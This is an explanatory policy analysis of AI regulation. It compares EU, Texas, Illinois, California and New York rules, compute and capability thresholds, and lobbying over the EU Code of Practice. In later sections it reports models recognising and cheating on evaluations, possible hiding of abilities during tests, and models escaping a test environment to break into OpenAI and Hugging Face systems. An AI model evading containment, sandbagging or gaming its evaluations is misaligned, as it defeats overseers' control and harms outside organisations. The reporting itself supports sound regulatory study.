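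NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day into the ban, that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. That is too early to judge the ban, but most of the websites evidently didn't close on their own. The maximum fine may not deter their operators much either. Jarovsky confirms that the lower limit for small companies applies to this ban too, so the operator of a website with a turnover of €1 million risks a fine of at most €70,000. Authorities may achieve more by cutting such websites off from app stores and payments than by fining them.

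### Texas: what the developer intended

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, signed in June 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, bans developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child pornography or illegal sexual deepfakes. A general chatbot has many purposes, so the ban would almost never apply to its developer, however easily users could make fake nudes of people with it. Even the maker of a nudification app might add a tool for trying on clothes and argue that producing nudes was not the app's only purpose.

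Other bans in the Texas law also depend on intent. Nobody may develop or deploy AI with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Under the law, a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate. If hiring software rejected women twice as often as equally qualified men, the state would still need other evidence, such as emails in which managers asked for that result.

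Only the state's attorney general can enforce these bans, and a company has 60 days to fix a violation after receiving notice. Fines range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it could not. A developer isn't liable just because someone else misuses its system.

Intent-based bans pose little risk to honest developers, who don't need to predict every use of their systems. But many harmful systems come from people who mean no harm. An employer who scores staff for anger to improve customer service does not intend to discriminate, so these bans wouldn't stop the scoring. An earlier version of the Texas bill would have restricted emotion inference without consent, but the adopted law has no such rule.

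### Illinois: who is using the system

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, forbids members of one profession, licensed therapists, to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, talk to clients as a therapist would, or "detect emotions or mental states". AI may draft treatment plans only if the therapist reviews and approves them. Therapists may also use AI for administrative work and record-keeping, but need the client's written consent if software records or transcribes a session.

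The ban on detecting emotions isn't limited to biometric data, so it appears to cover a client's written messages as well as their voice. Unlike the EU's emotion ban, it has no exception for medical reasons. The EU ban would not usually apply to therapy anyway, because it protects only workers and students.

The Illinois therapy law bars a psychologist in Chicago from using software to detect a client's distress, but the emotion ban leaves a psychologist in Paris free to do so. The emotion ban does bar a call centre in Paris from scoring its agents for anger. The Illinois therapy law does not stop a call centre in Chicago from doing this, although the state's separate biometric privacy law may require the agents' consent.

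A ban by profession is easy to supervise because the state already knows whom it has licensed. The Illinois regulator can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, and therapists also risk losing their licences. But the definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so a psychiatrist may be able to use a tool that is forbidden to a psychologist.

A stronger objection is that the ban takes emotion detection away from people trained to question its results. Someone in distress can still ask a general chatbot how they seem to be feeling. The law forbids companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, but it exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. An app can therefore try to stay outside the law by calling itself a wellness coach. Defenders of the law can reply that clients trust a therapist more than an app, so a wrong reading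 in a therapist's notes could do more damage.

### California: the workplace again

California's Assembly Bill 1221, introduced in 2025, would have come closest to the EU's emotion ban. It would have barred employers from using workplace surveillance tools that incorporate emotion recognition, gait recognition or the collection of neural data, and would have allowed facial recognition only for purposes such as unlocking a device or a door. The bill was limited to the workplace, but it restricted tools there based on the technologies they contained.

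That wording would have solved a problem European inspectors face, because an inspector who found a monitoring tool with a mood feature would not need a log showing that a manager had switched the feature on. But it could also have banned an otherwise useful product because of a feature nobody used, which would have given sellers a reason to offer a version without that feature.

The bill stalled in the Assembly's appropriations committee in 2025. A related bill, Assembly Bill 1331, would have restricted surveillance in places such as changing rooms and break rooms. It passed the Assembly that year but not the Senate. Another related bill, Senate Bill 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, would have limited employers' use of automated decisions and required them to notify workers. It passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its notification rules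 were too broad and covered even harmless tools.

The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed all three bills, and the state's union federation supported them. California's employers could see from the start what the bills would forbid, whereas employers lobbying in Brussels had begun with a draft that did not ban emotion recognition.

### What each trigger requires

| Law or bill | Trigger | What a regulator must prove | Who is bound | Likely way around it |
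|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU deepfake ban | Output | Intended purpose, or foreseeable output with poor safeguards; for users, purpose | Providers and professional users | Gateway websites, retrained open-weight models, operating from abroad |
| Texas AI law | Intent | What the company meant to do, sometimes as its only aim | Developers, distributors and deployers | Adding a lawful purpose, keeping the real one out of writing |
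| Illinois therapy law | Profession | A licensed therapist let AI detect emotions or mental states | Therapists other than physicians | Offering the service as self-help |
| California AB 1221 (not passed) | Workplace and technology | An employer used a surveillance tool that incorporates emotion recognition | Employers | Renaming the score, or using a general assistant and denying that it is a surveillance tool |

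Intent is the hardest of the three triggers to prove, because the evidence is usually in a company's own files. Output is the easiest to test from outside, because a regulator can send an image model a thousand requests and count the prohibited images it produces. The regulator still has to judge whether the provider's safeguards were adequate.

The emotion ban can't be rewritten in the same way, because emotion inference doesn't produce a distinctive output. A realistic nude of someone who never agreed to it is harmful whoever receives it. The sentence "she sounds angry" is harmless when a film student receives it about an actor, but it can lead a manager to deny an employee a promotion. A ban on the sentence would cover both cases, and a filter couldn't tell them apart from the words alone.

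Bans triggered by intent or profession would also fail to cover a manager who uploads a team's video calls and asks who is unhappy. The manager may want to help, so a ban based on bad intent wouldn't apply, and managers don't belong to a licensed profession that a state could regulate as Illinois regulates therapists. The question is objectionable because the manager has power over the people in the video, and a law can describe that power only by naming the relationship or the place where it exists.

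## How capability thresholds are set

Capability thresholds apply to the model and its developer, so they don't depend on whose voice is in a recording. Lawmakers have based them on the computing used in training, the model's performance on dangerous tasks, and the size of the developer.

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer takes on duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. Crossing the threshold almost never makes the model illegal, and a developer that meets its duties may sell the model to anyone, including a call centre.

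### Compute, ability and size

The EU sets its training compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The states' figure matches one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do in tests, such as help an untrained person make a pathogen. Neither the EU nor the three states have set a threshold for such tests. The states instead require the largest developers to choose their own. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large developers to publish how they define and apply the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk".

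That term covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An office mood monitor would fall far short of this definition.

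Deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold can take judgment. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its tests had not established that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons, but Anthropic applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule that out.

The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers." In all three states, this means a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's original law instead counted a developer as large if it had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models.

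Revenue is easy to check but a poor guide to danger. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet would not count as a large developer. It would still have to publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents, but the main fines in New York and Illinois apply only to large developers.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it exceeds a compute threshold, and the Digital Omnibus left this presumption unchanged, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

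Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the Act's criteria for designation, which include the number of parameters, training data, compute, test results and reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

A developer whose model meets the threshold can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, but it must supply evidence that the model is an exception, such as actual or forecast test results. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the rebuttal fails, the developer's duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so objecting doesn't delay them.

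More developers may take this route, because the compute threshold is fixed while the Act's standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP might have been among the best in 2024. A developer releasing it today could make a reasonable case that it no longer matches the leading models, even though its abilities would be no less dangerous.

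Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document the model for authorities and business customers. A provider whose model has systemic risk has four further duties:

- Evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it to find weaknesses.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
- Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office.
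- Protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and tampering.

Open-source developers are not exempt from these four obligations. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may learn this before training starts.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is less than half the maximum for breaking an Article 5 ban.

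The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). This is the closest the EU's threshold comes to a ban, but a restriction would follow an investigation of one model and would not apply to every model above the threshold.

### Working out a model's compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers choose how to estimate compute. For a common type of language model, they accept a simple formula:

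compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects that prediction, which gives the factor of 6.

A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

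6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model's developer has to notify the Commission but has no obligations under the three state laws, because the training compute is less than a fifth of their 10²⁶ threshold. The developer would need to train a model of the same size on about 83 trillion tokens to cross that threshold.

The European Commission (2025) accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. An error of that size makes no difference here, since the true figure would still be at least 1.26 × 10²⁵, above the threshold of 10²⁵. But a developer that honestly estimated 9 × 10²⁴ could have exceeded the threshold without knowing it.

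Whether a model crosses a compute threshold also depends on what computing the developer has to count. The Commission includes fine-tuning and the computing used to generate private training data, even data the developer later throws away. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger "parent" model from which the new one learned.

### The three state laws

California's law was the first in the United States to require standard safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York and Illinois then adopted most of California's law.

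| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million too | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same | Publish the same documents; report critical incidents within 72 hours; file a statement of ownership and contacts | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for not filing the statement | 1 January 2027 |
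| Illinois SB 315 | Same | As in New York, with whistleblower protection and a yearly independent audit | Same as New York | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The Illinois audit is the largest addition. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and has internal controls, so a clean report doesn't mean the model is safe.

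New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The rule is worded as a ban, but a developer can lift it by filing a form. The penalty is $1,000 a day, so ignoring the rule for a year would cost $365,000 plus any unpaid fees.

The other penalties are small as well. The 2026 amendment to New York's law cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation (previously $10 million) and $3 million for later ones (previously $30 million), as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. For a company with revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original law "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according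 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a national standard in practice, because developers offer their models throughout the country. The federal government may still contest them. A December 2025 executive order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But the order can't repeal a state law by itself.

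### Why compute can mislead

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this requirement was halving about every eight months for language models. If that pace has continued since the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, a developer could now use about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to match a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train at that time.

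In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. R1 was a further-trained version of an earlier model that used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the earlier model, about a third of the EU's threshold. R1 could therefore have escaped the presumption despite being one of the best models in the world, though the Commission could have designated it.

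Distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one, widens the gap. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model above writes 5 trillion tokens of training text for a model a tenth of its size. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, and training the small model takes another 6 × 10²³. The small model's total is 2.6 × 10²⁴, about a quarter of the EU's threshold, because the Commission doesn't count the 1.8 × 10²⁵ used to train the large model. New York's original law expressly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, but the amended version dropped that provision.

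A developer can also improve a trained model's answers by giving it more computing time per question, which thresholds based on training compute don't include. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's o3 on abstract puzzles in April 2025, the model solved 41% on its low-compute setting and 53% on its medium one. A customer who pays for more computing time may have a more capable system than the training figure suggests.

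A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will be ordinary products. The revenue test should exempt small companies from most of the paperwork, but a large company would have the same duties for an outdated model as for its best one.

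### Why ability tests can mislead

Testing a model directly seems a better way to find out what it can do, but the model may recognise the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models a mix of test and ordinary transcripts. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. OpenAI models went further in 2026, when they broke out of a test environment to cheat on their own evaluation, as Stan reported.

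A model that recognises a test could hide an ability that would lead to restrictions. Its developer also has an incentive to test half-heartedly if a legal duty begins at a certain score. Even honest testers get different results depending on the instructions, tools and time they give the model. An evaluator who ran o3 only on its low setting would have recorded 41% and missed the higher score.

These problems mostly push scores down, so a high score is much better evidence than a low one. If a model designs a working cyberattack in a test, it has that ability, but if it fails, the testers may just have prompted it badly. However, clearing a model under a safety threshold usually means showing that it can't do something, and the evidence for that is weakest.

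Popular benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once most score near the top. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, gives this as a reason not to rely fully on benchmarks yet. The European Commission expects outside evaluators' methods to be inconsistent at first.

### Compute as a first filter

Compute is best defended as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use it this way and rely on other evidence to decide which safeguards a model needs. Developers have to plan their computing before training begins, so they can notify a regulator about a model before anyone can test it. A model also can't lower its compute figure by recognising that someone is measuring it.

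The EU's rule follows this design quite closely. A developer caught by the filter by mistake can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that the filter misses. The second correction is less reliable, because the Commission must first learn that the model exists, and its developer has no reason to report it. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also calls for the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improve, but in July 2026 the threshold was still 10²⁵.

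The compute thresholds in the three state laws are harder to defend because those laws have no equivalent way to designate a model below the threshold. DeepSeek's R1 would have fallen outside all three, regardless of its test results.

### The 2023 fight over foundation models

The EU came close to adopting no binding rules of this kind. In spring 2023, Parliament proposed duties for makers of "foundation models", then a common name for general-purpose models. *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, an article in Social Europe by the campaigner Bram Vranken, describes how two European start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, pressed their governments to resist. Mistral's head of EU relations, the former French digital minister Cédric O, also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

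French, German and Italian officials met technology companies in October. In November the three governments argued in a joint paper that the risk lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself. They proposed codes of conduct for foundation models, with no penalties at first.

This was an argument for regulating uses, although France was also seeking exceptions to the bans on police uses. Vranken's account shows that the start-ups had access to their governments and wanted the same result, but it doesn't prove that they changed anyone's mind. France and Germany also had their own reasons to protect national companies that might compete with American ones.

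In December the negotiators agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for models with systemic risk. They left much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which gave companies another chance to influence the rules.

### The 2025 fight over the Code of Practice

The Code describes how providers can meet their duties. Providers that sign it can expect simpler supervision, and the Commission may reduce a fine because of commitments they have kept. Those that don't sign must show compliance by other means and may receive more requests for information.

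According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, nearly 400 organisations took part in the drafting, but only the companies that make models attended dedicated workshops with the experts leading the work. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when organisers told them that just minor changes were still possible. Google, however, complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

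The investigation also found ties between the companies and the consultants who helped the Commission run the process. One consultant was CEPS, the think tank that analysed the consultation on the Article 5 bans. Its corporate members included Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Insiders said the consultants mainly organised meetings and summarised comments, so the ties alone don't show that they changed the text.

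The clearest evidence of influence concerns discrimination. The second draft listed large-scale, illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that providers had to assess. Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked for that assessment to be optional, and the third draft made it optional. This is stronger evidence than a count of meetings, but the US government was also pressing the EU to weaken the Code, and the drafters may have had other reasons for the change.

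The final Code, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider whether a model creates other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights. The change left the Code focused on disasters and made it less useful against everyday harms such as biased hiring.

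Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed the code of practice, while xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused. Meta still had to meet its duties under the AI Act.

By 2026 some developers had become more willing to accept rules on models, at least in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, and it passed the state's House unanimously. The companies may have welcomed the audits, and may also have preferred three similar state laws to many different ones, especially since the fines were small.

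### Proposals to forbid capabilities

New York came closest to turning a threshold into a ban. Its original bill, as published by the State Senate, would have required large developers to adopt safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm and barred them from deploying a frontier model that would create such a risk. The amended law contains neither rule. A developer must follow its own safety framework, but it may change that framework, including its capability thresholds, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

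Campaigners want governments to set limits that companies can't rewrite. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. Its examples include forbidden uses, such as mass surveillance and AI control of nuclear weapons, and forbidden abilities, such as a system being able to copy itself without human approval. As of early December 2026, no such agreement appears to be public.

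A month after the red lines call, the Future of Life Institute, a US campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern AI.

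A ban on an ability is attractive when a single failure could do irreversible harm, because a fine afterwards would not undo it. The ban would also prohibit a developer from knowingly releasing a model with a dangerous ability. But nobody can test a model for superintelligence until it has been built, and if it turns out to be superintelligent, its developer will already have broken the ban. Some dangerous abilities are also hard to separate from useful ones. For example, a model that understands how viruses spread could help to make a vaccine or a weapon.

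An enforceable ban would therefore probably need a substitute that inspectors can measure in advance, such as compute. A draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the 200-billion-parameter model in the example above would take 18 times that much compute. Because better algorithms would gradually make smaller training runs dangerous, the draft would also restrict some AI research, so governments would have to police scientists' work as well as data centres.

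## Choosing between a setting and a threshold

The AI Act contains both a setting-based ban and a capability threshold. The two rarely matter for the same system, and some harms fall under neither.

### Five cases

The table applies both rules to five systems, using the Commission's reading of the emotion ban. Anyone can download the open model in the fourth row, and somebody has retrained it to break into company networks.

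| Case | Emotion ban | Systemic-risk threshold | When the law acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small voice classifier ranks call-centre staff by anger | Forbids it, and binds both the seller and the employer | Doesn't apply, because the model is far too small | Before harm, since sale and use are both illegal |
| A frontier chatbot judges staff mood from their messages | Doesn't apply, because text isn't biometric data | Binds the chatbot's developer, but its duties don't concern office mood checks | Neither rule acts on this harm. Data protection law sets conditions before use |
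| A police lie detector analyses suspects' faces | Doesn't apply, because a suspect is not a worker or student | Doesn't apply to a small, specialised model | Before use, through high-risk duties on the seller and the police, but only from December 2027 |
| A small open model, retrained to attack networks | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply, because the model is too small | Mostly after harm, through criminal law against the attacker |
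| An agent breaks out of a test before release | Doesn't apply, because nobody is inferring a worker's or student's emotions | Binds the developer, if its duties cover unreleased models, which is disputed | Before harm, through risk assessment and security, and afterwards, through incident reports |

A legislature could close two of these gaps by extending the emotion ban to text and police interviews. A similar amendment would not help with the escaped agent, because nobody can list in advance the places it might reach.

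The retrained open model is the hardest case for either design. Its original developer stayed below the threshold and may not know that the new version exists, while the person who retrained it is already willing to break the law.

"Before harm" is also less true of the emotion ban than the table suggests. Nobody inspects a mood monitor before it goes on sale, so an authority will probably learn of it only after an employer has used it to score some staff. A developer that crosses the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, which may give the regulator time to examine the model before it reaches customers.

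### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of several models whose safeguards it had reduced for the tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to a research model used only internally, although Stan reports that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, also took part.

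OpenAI and two independent research firms published reports on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In its report, OpenAI admitted that it had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). A company that has already seen its models escape can hardly argue that it could not have foreseen another escape.

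Anthropic disclosed a similar failure, in which its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The intrusion did not happen in a regulated setting. OpenAI had not sold the models to Hugging Face or used them to assess anyone there. A rule on use also fits poorly, because nobody had chosen to use the models against Hugging Face. That leaves rules on the model or its developer, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's rules cover such a case.

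### Whether the research exemption covers the tests

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that put those models on the EU market. Its definition of these models excludes any used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, calls this a structural gap because a model escaped while still in internal testing.

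OpenAI could rely on two exemptions in the AI Act. Article 2(6) covers AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development on a system or model before it reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo's legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines both and concludes that whether the Act applies to models used only in-house remains an open question.

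Article 2(6) is the weaker defence for a company that sells AI. One of the Act's recitals distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which this exemption does not cover. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model trained in a laboratory to study deception would be exempt, but work to improve the company's next product would not.

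Pistillo accepts that size is an imperfect test, because some pure science projects, such as the particle collider at CERN, are enormous. But a commercial developer's tests of some of its most capable models look much more like product research than pure science, and the conditions in July were evidently not well controlled.

Article 2(8) suits OpenAI better because it expressly mentions testing. But it stops applying once a system enters service, and the Act counts a provider's own use as putting a system into service. On Pistillo's reading, a general-purpose model comes under the Act when its developer builds it into a system that its own staff use, even if no customer sees it. The outcome could therefore depend on whether OpenAI's researchers were already using the internal model for their work during the tests. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns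 companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is outside the Act.

The Act's wording gives the Commission some support. The duty to reduce systemic risk covers risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. *Generally Speaking* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports the Commission's view that a model's life cycle begins with its main training run and that the duties apply throughout. OpenAI could reply that both points concern only models that eventually reach the market. Recital 97 states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but a recital can't override an article, as Pistillo notes in another context.

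Another argument is weaker than it looks. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were real. But the Act uses that phrase for trials that a company arranges outside the laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI did not arrange for its models to escape.

The exemption is weakest for Sol, because if Sol was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI was not testing it before release. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the intrusion but may not require reports of future incidents, such as an escape involving only unreleased models.

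OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the intrusion. It filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv says the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

American legislators have proposed a similar exemption. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. As *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains, the bill cites the intrusion as an example of AI evading human control, but requires incident reports only for events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Read literally, it would not require a report of the incident it cites. The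 draft dates from before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so its drafters may not have had such a case in mind.

### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission confirmed on 29 August that it had sent its first requests for information to makers of the most advanced models. Huxiu reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. The requests concern security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

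Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, says the requests went to those two companies in October, so there may have been more than one round. The Commission asked, among other things, whether the breaches had affected EU-based organisations.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson for the Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers. By 6 December the Commission had announced no formal proceedings against either company.

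According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This is probably its best argument, because it concerns how the company behaved as well as whether a particular model was on the market. OpenAI's decision to continue after the escapes in May would be important evidence. But the Commission has only had the power to fine model developers since 2 August, so OpenAI could contest a fine for what it did in May or July.

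### The argument for regulating use

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut their models down. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" and set strict standards for even basic tasks if a large model performed them. He also warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security.

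Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, also opposed the bill and argues for laws against harmful uses instead of rules on development. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He argues that the motor's maker can't ensure that every product built with it will be safe. Both have a financial interest in lighter rules for developers, but the argument works well for the call centre, where a ban on scoring staff for anger stops the harmful practice without restricting any other use of voice analysis.

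Newsom's later decisions weaken the veto as an argument against thresholds. An expert group that he convened reported in June 2025 that training compute was the most attractive cost-based threshold, though lawmakers should usually combine it with other measures. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses a compute threshold but imposes much lighter duties than the vetoed bill. This suggests that the burden on developers mattered at least as much to him as the choice of trigger.

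Others have replied that some of the riskiest uses take place inside the companies that develop AI. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes companies using "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request. These models may also be able to change code or start training another model. A law could regulate such internal deployment as a use, but a regulator would struggle to find it, because no customers would be there to complain and outside researchers would have no product to examine.

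The EU's experience also counts against relying on use alone. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, Uuk rejects the claim that general-purpose models made the law obsolete, because the EU added separate rules for them during the negotiations. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, but accepts that enforcement will show whether the added rules were enough. Uuk defends the Act as a whole but concedes that the original draft, which regulated uses, needed more.

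### The argument for regulating models

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues set out the main case for regulating models. They argue that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly through theft, copying or open publication. A law that applies only after a harmful use may therefore come too late. They propose safety standards, registration and possibly licences, with risk assessments before a developer releases a model.

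The July intrusion supports their concern about unexpected behaviour but complicates their remedy, because the harm resulted from OpenAI running the kind of test that regulators want developers to run before release.

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) had warned of a similar problem with agents trained to pursue goals over long periods. Such an agent might behave well whenever it recognised a test, and a test that gave it a real opportunity to misbehave could itself be dangerous. The paper concluded that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should control the resources needed to build them.

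The intrusion makes that warning more credible, but it doesn't prove that safe testing is impossible, because OpenAI had seen its models escape weeks earlier and could have stopped. A ban would also need a workable definition of "sufficiently capable". Research cited by Pistillo found that the length of software tasks AI could complete with about a 50% success rate doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If that pace continued, the best systems would go from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in 21 months, and a limit set just above one hour at the start would forbid most of that range.

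Other critics doubt that regulators can enforce rules on models effectively. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, but developers still largely decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these decisions, which would make developers disclose them without dictating them.

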